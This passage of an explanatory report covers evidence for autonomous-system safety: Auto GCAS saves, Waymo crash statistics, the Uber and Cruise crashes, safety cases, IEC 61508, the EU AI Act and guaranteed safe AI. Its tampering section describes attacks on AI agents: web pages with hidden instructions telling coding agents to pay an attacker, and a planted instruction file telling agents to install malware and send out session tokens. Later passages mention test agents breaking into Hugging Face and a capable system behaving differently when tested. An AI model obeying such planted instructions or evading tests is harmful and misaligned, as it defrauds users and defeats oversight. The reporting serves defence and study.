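Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. One of the pilots was a student who passed out in a hard turn over Arizona and regained consciousness after the software had begun levelling the jet. Popular Science describes two more pilots who lost consciousness, both over Nevada in 2020. In one case, the software took over at about 2,600 feet.

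The published tallies differ, probably because they stop at different dates. After a save in July 2020, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* counts 12 F-16s and three F-22s, including an F-22 whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska.

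Each save is strong evidence that the system prevented a crash, since a jet diving with an unconscious pilot will almost certainly crash unless something intervenes. The tallies are much weaker evidence of its reliability. They leave out flying hours, needless takeovers and crashes the system failed to prevent, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. AFRL's figure that the system can prevent 98% of crashes of this type is an estimate, not a count of actual outcomes.

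The system is limited by its reliance on GPS and the stored map, and it does not prevent mid-air collisions, which AFRL blames for about 24% of F-16 losses. A version that covers both ground and mid-air collisions passed its flight tests in 2017, but it needs a data link between aircraft that was not ready for service.

Taiwan's F-16s did not yet have the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) when one of them disappeared off the east coast in January 2026. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) quotes a former F-16 instructor who warned against blaming the crash on the lack of Auto GCAS, because the system takes its data from the mission computer and cannot act if that computer has failed. The air force has since said that a computer failure could have caused the crash, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026). Auto GCAS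 is meant for emergencies like one a month before the crash, when another Taiwanese pilot passed out, fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet, and woke only after a colleague called repeatedly over the radio.

A delivery drone could use the same method to avoid buildings on its map, but not an unmapped obstacle like the crane in Tolleson.

### Driverless cars against human drivers

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, including 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67 million in Los Angeles. It compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it publishes, and include crashes that were not the Waymo car's fault.

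| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Injury in a pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Injury in a cyclist crash | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |

Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, while rear-end injury crashes fell by 48%.

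The figures for human drivers are estimates, and Waymo adjusts them in two ways. About 32% of injury crashes in the US go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to have more crashes. The resulting benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Even if the San Francisco benchmark were twice as high as it should be, Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 80% below the correct benchmark.

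Waymo did this analysis itself, although it publishes the data and has published the methods in peer-reviewed journals. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, made its own comparison. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024.

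The researchers took the crash reports that companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, removed duplicates, and judged which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, 22% met that standard, and 64 of those involved a Waymo without a driver. Because there were only 64 crashes, random variation alone gives a range of roughly 59% to 75% for the overall reduction.

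Waymo's cars had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction, but that counts only injuries, covers a later period and uses the adjusted benchmark. The evidence that these cars cause fewer injuries is therefore stronger than the evidence that they have fewer crashes of every kind in every city.

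Both comparisons use the average human driver, including people who are drunk or tired, so they do not show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. The cities have little snow, and the human benchmark in Waymo's analysis excludes freeways. The results also cover only Waymo. IIHS counted 50 qualifying crashes for Cruise, another robotaxi company, and 10 for Zoox, but neither company disclosed its mileage, so outsiders could not calculate their crash rates.

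### Recalls

A recall identifies a specific fault that a company or regulator has found. For a driverless car, the remedy is usually a software update, and the car may stay in service throughout. Waymo made its first recall in February 2024, after two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and Waymo's software wrongly predicted the pickup's movement both times. Later recalls followed a collision with a utility pole in 2024 and a series of low-speed collisions with gates and chains. In December 2025 the company recalled about 3,000 cars because some had driven past school buses stopped for children.

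The school-bus fault would not appear in the crash figures, because an illegal pass that hits nobody is not a crash. Records of near misses and traffic violations can reveal such a danger before anyone is hurt.

### How many miles prove what

The rule of three, used earlier to set limits on the rates of drone accidents and false alarms, can be derived as follows. If accidents happen at a rate r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn), which is 5% when rn = ln 20 ≈ 3. If the rate were above 3/n, n miles without an accident would occur less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the rate.

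In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they have fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show a lower rate with 95% confidence, a driverless fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death.

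Waymo's 271.3 million miles fall just short of 275 million. Its fleet averaged about 12 million miles a month between the end of 2024 and June 2026, so it probably passed 275 million in July. But its record includes fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then hit and killed the rider.

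Neither death appears to have been the Waymo's fault, but a comparison that counts every crash for human drivers must count every crash for Waymo too. With two deaths over n miles, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is about 6.3/n, instead of the 3/n that applies with no deaths. Over 271.3 million miles, that is 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate of 1.09. The fleet would need a total of about 578 million miles, with no further deaths, to lower the bound to the human rate.

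The national death rate is also a poor match for a city taxi because it includes fast rural roads, where crashes kill more often, and counts deaths rather than vehicles in crashes. Waymo explains why the unit matters with an example in which two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. There is one crash per 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed after 100. A driverless fleet with one crash per 100 miles would look twice as dangerous as those drivers if its rate were compared with one crash per 200 miles.

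Less severe crashes are more common, so their rates can be compared with the human benchmark sooner. Waymo's cars had three crashes that caused serious injury or death in 271.3 million miles, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.029 per million miles, far below the human benchmark of 0.21. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer serious injuries than human drivers, but there is still little evidence about deaths alone.

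All these calculations assume that crashes are independent and that the system stays the same. The two Phoenix cars that hit the same truck violated the first assumption, because every car in a fleet runs the same software and can make the same mistake. Software updates violate the second. If a new version differed so much that the old miles no longer counted, a month of 12 million miles without a death would show only that the death rate was below 25 per 100 million miles, a limit about 23 times the human rate. Engineers normally change only part of the software, so the old miles still provide some evidence, but the formula doesn't measure how much.

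By the same arithmetic, showing that a delivery drone seriously injures someone on fewer than one flight in 10 million requires 30 million flights without such an injury. At 6,000 flights a day, that would take almost 14 years.

### Tampering attempts and actual harm

Attackers have put instructions for AI agents on live websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. One site posed as software documentation and told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key, with the money going to the attacker. The other imitated a cryptocurrency service and told agents to treat it as the genuine one. In both cases the attackers hid the instructions from human visitors and manipulated search results so that agents would be more likely to find the site.

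Zscaler then tested its own agent on the sites with each of 26 language models. Four of the models made the fraudulent payment. Two others rated the imitation site as genuine, but no model did so when the agent also had the real site for comparison. These results from a closed test environment show that the attacks can work on some current models, but Mascellino reports no cases of agents paying in ordinary use.

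In July 2025 an attacker got a destructive instruction past Amazon's checks and into an official update of its coding assistant for a popular programming tool. Amazon stated that the instruction did not run because of a mistake in the attacker's code, and that no customer lost anything.

Scanners on public sites that host AI models mostly find ordinary malware. Some common model formats can contain a program that runs when someone opens the file. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 such malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest of these sites, and suspected that researchers rather than criminals had uploaded at least one. By April 2025 another company, Protect AI, had scanned 1.41 million of the site's repositories and flagged 51,700 models as unsafe or suspicious. That number does not measure attacks, because "suspicious" covers any file whose code the scanner cannot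 confirm is safe. Neither count includes the backdoors described earlier, which are hidden in a model's weights and contain no program for a scanner to find.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face, according to the independent evaluator METR.

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that researchers suspect of trying to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site for US government contractors. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, later found popular chatbots citing the network's sites. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked ten chatbots about false stories from the network, and they repeated the stories in about a third of their answers.

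An academic audit later that year got a much lower figure. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reported in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that about 5% of answers from four chatbots repeated such claims and 8% cited the network. The citations appeared mainly on obscure questions that few other sources covered. The team attributed them to web searches that found little else, which would not require the text to have entered any training data. The network has published on a huge scale and some of its text has reached users, but neither test shows that it has changed a model's weights.

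None of these findings can be turned into a rate, because nobody has counted how many agents visited Zscaler's two sites or how many people ran the models that JFrog found. Security companies also find clumsier attacks more easily, and they sell protection against what they report. A successful backdoor might never be reported, because the system's owner would have no reason to suspect it. The small number of confirmed losses is therefore weak evidence that tampering is rare. The rule of three does not help, since it assumes that every event would have been detected.

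### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. A safety driver was behind the wheel. The NTSB published its investigation the following year.

The car was travelling at about 44 mph and had enough room to stop when its sensors detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then kept switching between classifications, including unknown object and bicycle. Each change erased the record of her earlier movement, so the software failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing.

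Uber's software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting because false alarms had been causing hard braking. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. By a rough calculation, braking at 7 m/s² without the delay would have reduced the impact speed to below 20 mph.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that system on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them. The last safeguard was the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone. Uber had earlier reduced the crew from two people to one and rarely checked whether its drivers were paying attention. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and criticised Uber's safety management and Arizona's weak oversight.

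Uber's one-second delay and Auto GCAS's late pull-up are both meant to avoid needless interventions. Auto GCAS waits only as long as it can still prevent the collision, whereas Uber's delay was fixed and used up the time the car needed.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

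Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, with engineers from the consultancy Exponent. They found that the software had mistaken the collision for an impact on the car's side. Pulling over is usually the safest response to a side impact because it clears the road, but after a frontal collision with a pedestrian the car should have stayed still. A side camera had the pedestrian's legs in view throughout, but the software did not recognise them as part of a person. The safeguard worked as designed, but it acted on false information and caused further injury. The Amazon test drones that stopped their propellers in mid-air failed in the same way.

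Cruise's staff then showed regulators a video of the crash, but poor internet connections interrupted it in some meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. The company's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responds to collisions. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and it admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report.

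This also matters for the crash statistics, because both Waymo and IIHS count driverless crashes from company reports to NHTSA. Waymo argues that it is highly unlikely to have missed any injury crash, since the rules are strict and its cars' sensors record every impact. IIHS agrees that companies report more completely than ordinary drivers. But the Cruise case shows that a company can report a crash and omit the most serious part, so regulators need access to the recordings as well as the reports.

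### Tay, 2016

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned partly from its conversations, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within a day it was posting racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. On 25 March Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, wrote that a group of users had exploited a weakness in a coordinated attack, and that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked that one.

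Many of the worst posts repeated what users had told Tay to say. Lee did not explain how much of the rest Tay had learned from them, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the incident was data poisoning in the strict sense. Either way, Tay had no reliable check on what strangers could get it to publish under Microsoft's name.

Microsoft also had a reassuring field record from XiaoIce, its similar chatbot in China, which had some 40 million users. Most of those users were not trying to break it, so the record could not show how Tay would respond to people who were.

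### A planted instruction file, 2026

Many coding agents look for an instruction file in their working folder and follow it. Developers use these files to explain how a project works. In 2026 the security company Forever Security found one on a customer's computer that nobody there had written, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. It looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions to install malware and send out the user's session tokens, which let whoever holds them act as that user. Forever Security reports that it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage.

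The investigators could not determine how the file got onto the computer. They suspect that a compromised website saved it to the downloads folder, since browsers let sites save some kinds of file there without asking. They reproduced the attack with two widely used agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The evidence comes from one security company, and TechRadar does not report how many other computers had such a file.

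No safeguard checked who had written the instructions. Browsers allow these downloads because they assume a text file is harmless until a person acts on it, but an agent that reads the folder can act on the file without a person. The agents were working as their makers intended, so according to Forever Security there was no bug to fix. It advises users never to start an agent in the downloads folder, to read any instruction file they did not write, and to keep approval prompts and sandboxes switched on. Anyone who finds a planted file should assume that the attacker already has the session tokens and replace them.

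## Evidence that standards and laws require

A company that wants to fly delivery drones over gardens has to convince a regulator, and usually an insurer, that the drones are safe enough. Proofs, experiments and field records each support part of that conclusion, and a safety case combines them in one document. It contains a claim about the system in a stated use, an argument that breaks the claim into smaller ones, and evidence for each smaller claim. It also lists the argument's assumptions so that people can check whether they still hold.

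Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case can fail when the people who write it have already decided on the conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, although engineers had finished its safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the case had missed serious dangers, and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

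### A safety case for the drone

Suppose the company claims that its drone hits a person less than once in 10 million flight hours when flying in daylight and light winds over suburbs it has mapped. The company could support that claim with five smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The shield blocks every movement that could bring the drone too close to a reported person | A proof | People and gusts move no faster than the environment model allows, and reported positions are right to within a metre |
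| The vision system reports every person near the route, to within a metre | Tests on recorded and staged scenes, some with altered images | The scenes resemble the gardens on the route |
| If a sensor fails, the drone lands on clear ground | Flight tests with disabled sensors | The other sensors can find clear ground |
| Nobody has tampered with the software, the weights or the training data | Signatures, provenance records and backdoor scans | Suppliers are honest, or the scans would expose them |
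| Nothing has happened in service that contradicts the other claims | Flight logs and incident reports | Staff report every incident, and the software and conditions have not changed |

The vision system is the weakest link, because the shield's proof relies on the positions that the vision system reports. Suppose the drone meets a person near its route once in ten flight hours and, in the worst case, hits anyone it fails to detect. To meet the target, the vision system may miss at most one person in a million. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take three million independent test scenes without a miss. A company with 10,000 such scenes could show only that the miss rate is below 3 in 10,000, a limit 300 times too high.

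Those figures cover only chance misses. A poisoned vision model could pass all three million scenes and still fail when its trigger appeared. The second claim therefore also depends on the fourth, and evidence for the fourth is much harder to express as a rate.

The company can rely less on perfect detection. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a perception component report how uncertain each detection is and under what conditions it is reliable, and output "unknown" when those conditions fail. A shield could then treat an unknown patch of garden as occupied. The drone would make more detours, but detection failures would cause fewer collisions.

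### Failure rates too low to test

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, such as an emergency brake engaging when it should. IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, defines four safety integrity levels. For a function in frequent or continuous use, the limit is 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour at level 1 and falls tenfold with each level, to 10⁻⁸ at level 4. The drone's target of one collision in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, equals the limit for level 3.

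Showing with 95% confidence that the rate of dangerous failures is below 10⁻⁷ per hour would take 30 million hours (3/10⁻⁷) of testing without one. A single drone flying continuously would need more than 3,400 years, and a fleet making 6,000 ten-minute flights a day would need 82 years. One dangerous failure during testing would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours.

For hardware, engineers therefore calculate a system's dangerous failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. Suppose an obstacle detector fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, and a separate emergency brake fails to respond once in every 10,000 times it is needed. If the two fail independently, the combined rate is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour. Tests can support both figures: 3,000 failure-free hours for the detector and 30,000 successful trials for the brake.

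The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the detector and the brake fail independently. If 1% of the detector's failures also disable the brake, the combined rate is about 10⁻⁵, a hundred times higher than if the failures were independent. Fog or a fault in a shared power supply could disable both by accident, and an attacker would try to disable both deliberately.

Software does not wear out, and a program with a bug fails every time the same conditions arise. For software, IEC 61508 therefore recommends development methods, such as tracing every requirement to the code that meets it, instead of requiring a calculated failure rate. These methods become stricter at each level. A neural network fits neither approach, because it has no parts with known failure rates and nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults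 at level 2 and above.

### Standards for learned components

Newer standards call for a safety case, control over the training data, and monitoring after release. They do not require a company to prove a very low failure rate by testing the network alone.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is built around the safety case. It lists hazards and common mistakes that the case must address, but sets no pass mark for road tests. It also requires the company to track indicators that would show when one of the case's assumptions has become false. For the drone, one indicator could be how often its lidar detects a person its camera missed.

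ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Engineers start from the safety requirements of the whole vehicle and work out what the learned component must do and which of its errors the rest of the vehicle can tolerate. They must then show that the training and test data match those requirements and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Aviation's software rules need more work to accommodate machine learning, because they depend heavily on tracing code to requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed an alternative called learning assurance, in which developers document and check the data, the training process and how well the model handles new inputs. Its 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, which are less autonomous than a drone that chooses its own movements without human approval.

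Complying with these standards shows that a company has worked through the right questions, but its answers can still be wrong, as they were for the Nimrod. The value of a safety case therefore depends on whether someone independent tries to find flaws in it.

### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts the strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include the safety components of many regulated products and AI used in areas such as recruitment and critical infrastructure. *Article 15* requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions.

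The article treats accidents and attacks separately. A system must be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, and backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. If the system keeps learning after release, its developers must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into its later inputs. The provider must also take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks by unauthorised people who try to change the system's behaviour. The article lists poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial examples. It does not mention prompt injection, though a planted instruction would probably count as an input designed to make the model err.

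Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical requirements. One provider might have a certificate that covers nine altered training examples and another only a filter for odd wording, yet both could call their protection appropriate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and offers guidance for the standards and benchmarks that must make them specific.

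A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law, but these standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one standard had appeared by October 2026, and it covers quality management.

The delay is one reason why the EU postponed the high-risk rules. They were due to start applying in August 2026. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the dates are now:

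- 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, credit and critical infrastructure
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices

These dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Most systems already in use by then will fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

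Article 15 will not apply directly to the delivery drone, because the AI Act leaves aircraft to aviation law. The Omnibus instead requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components, but sets no deadline for them. The company's dispatch agent is probably not high-risk, because reading customers' delivery notes is not one of the listed areas. Article 15, which addresses poisoning and adversarial inputs most directly, may therefore cover neither the drone nor the agent.

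### The EU Machinery Regulation

A robot arm that loads the drones at the depot would come under different rules, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery. This regulation excludes aircraft and applies from 20 January 2027. Its requirements on tampering are more concrete than Article 15's:

- Manufacturers must identify the software and data that are critical to safety, and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption.
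- The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, whether legitimate or not.
- Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts" by outsiders to create a hazard.
- Records of interventions, and of the safety software versions uploaded after sale, must cover five years from each upload.

The regulation also covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Such a machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings, even during learning, in a way that could create a hazard. According to a summary by the European Parliament, an outside body must assess any safety function that relies on this kind of machine learning. But the regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that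 learned in the factory and never changes afterwards.

The requirement to stay within a task and movement space is the kind of safety constraint that shields enforce, so a shield or barrier function would be a natural way to meet it. A planted backdoor is harder to address because the machine's log would show who installed a new model, but not whether data had been poisoned before the installation.

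The Omnibus also took machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk rules. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* argues that until then, no binding rules on matters such as data quality will cover AI safety functions in machines. Its example is a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of why. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), however, says that the EU's stated aim is to reorganise these duties without abolishing them, and that the existing safety requirements still apply.

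Both are partly right. The gap before August 2028 comes mainly from the postponement, since the AI Act's own rules for AI in products now start on the same day. The removal of machinery will matter if the Commission's new requirements are late or weak. As for the forklift, the regulation does require self-evolving machines to record data on safety decisions and keep it for a year. But the data is only for demonstrating compliance when an authority asks for it, so an injured worker's representative may never see it.

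### California's rules for driverless vehicles

In April 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted the rules it describes in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules require a safety case covering the vehicle's hardware, software and operations, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. The DMV can judge the case, refuse a permit, or revoke one if the vehicles pose an unreasonable risk, PYMNTS reports.

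Companies must also test in two phases, first with a safety driver and then without. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (Covington & Burling, 2026) gives the total required before commercial service as 100,000 miles for light vehicles and a million for heavy ones. Even if nobody were seriously hurt in 100,000 miles, the 3/n rule would support only the claim that the rate is below 30 serious injuries per million miles. That limit is more than 140 times the human benchmark of 0.21 that Waymo uses. The required mileage can expose a bad system but cannot show that a vehicle is safer than a human driver, so most of the evidence for that must come from the safety case.

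Miles driven before a system changes may not show how it performs afterward, and the rules partly address this. A company that makes any of seven listed changes, such as raising the level of automation or operating on new days of the week, needs a modified permit, which requires additional mileage and safety-case work.

### Guaranteed safe AI

All of these regimes accept arguments that combine some proof with a lot of testing. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that this will not be enough for powerful AI systems, and that their developers should have to provide a quantitative guarantee. The proposal has three components:

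1. An environment model (they call it a world model) describes how the system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
2. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

An absolute shield is a small example, with the safety-game calculation as its verifier.

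The argument against relying on tests is that testers can miss things. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. A backdoor may be undetectable, and a capable system might recognise when it is being tested and behave differently. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

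Critics reply that the model and the specification are the hard part. Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that the physical world is too complex, and measurements of it too imprecise, for strong proofs about the most serious threats. Specifications can also be hard to write. A rule that a dispatch agent may release a parcel only to its addressee is easy to formalise, but "do not harm the customer" requires mathematical definitions of harm and of causing it, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither is easy to define in general.

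They answer that the model can be deliberately loose, as long as it includes everything that might happen, like the range of possible gusts in a robust shield. For the specification, they suggest defining harm separately for each use, or checking a system against several specifications at once. They also point out that testing relies on demanding assumptions, chiefly that future inputs will resemble the test inputs.

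These replies work well for machines with a narrow job, although the environment model can't be too permissive. A drone whose model allowed people to appear anywhere at any speed would never take off. For a general assistant that advises millions of people, nobody has an environment model that is both broad enough to be true and specific enough to prove anything useful. The proposal is therefore much closer to practical use for drones than for the AI systems that most worry its supporters.

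### How ARIA changed its programme

The largest test of the idea is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 proposal, designed it. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings with mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper". Part of the money was for training specialised AI systems to use the programme's mathematical tools.

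In November 2025 ARIA cancelled that part while it was still selecting teams. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, that general-purpose AI would probably soon acquire the needed skills anyway, and that the selection was more likely than not to end without a successful team.

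*Safeguarded AI* (2026), the revised plan from the new programme director, Nora Ammann, moves the £18 million set aside for that work into open-source tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. Ammann's second reason for the change of direction is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient to advanced AI.

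The first application is cybersecurity, where Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids. ARIA says it chose this area because AI-assisted attacks are a growing threat and software gives faster feedback. Software also avoids much of the critics' objection, because a program's behaviour is far easier to model exactly than a physical setting with people in it. An earlier US military programme, HACMS, showed that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter.

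The change only partly avoids the objection. Ammann expects that as AI reduces the work needed to produce proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still check. Some of the new tools are meant to help with that checking, for example by finding cases missing from a specification or warning during use when observations no longer fit the environment model. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and Ammann lists as an open question how quickly these methods can spread from cybersecurity to other fields.
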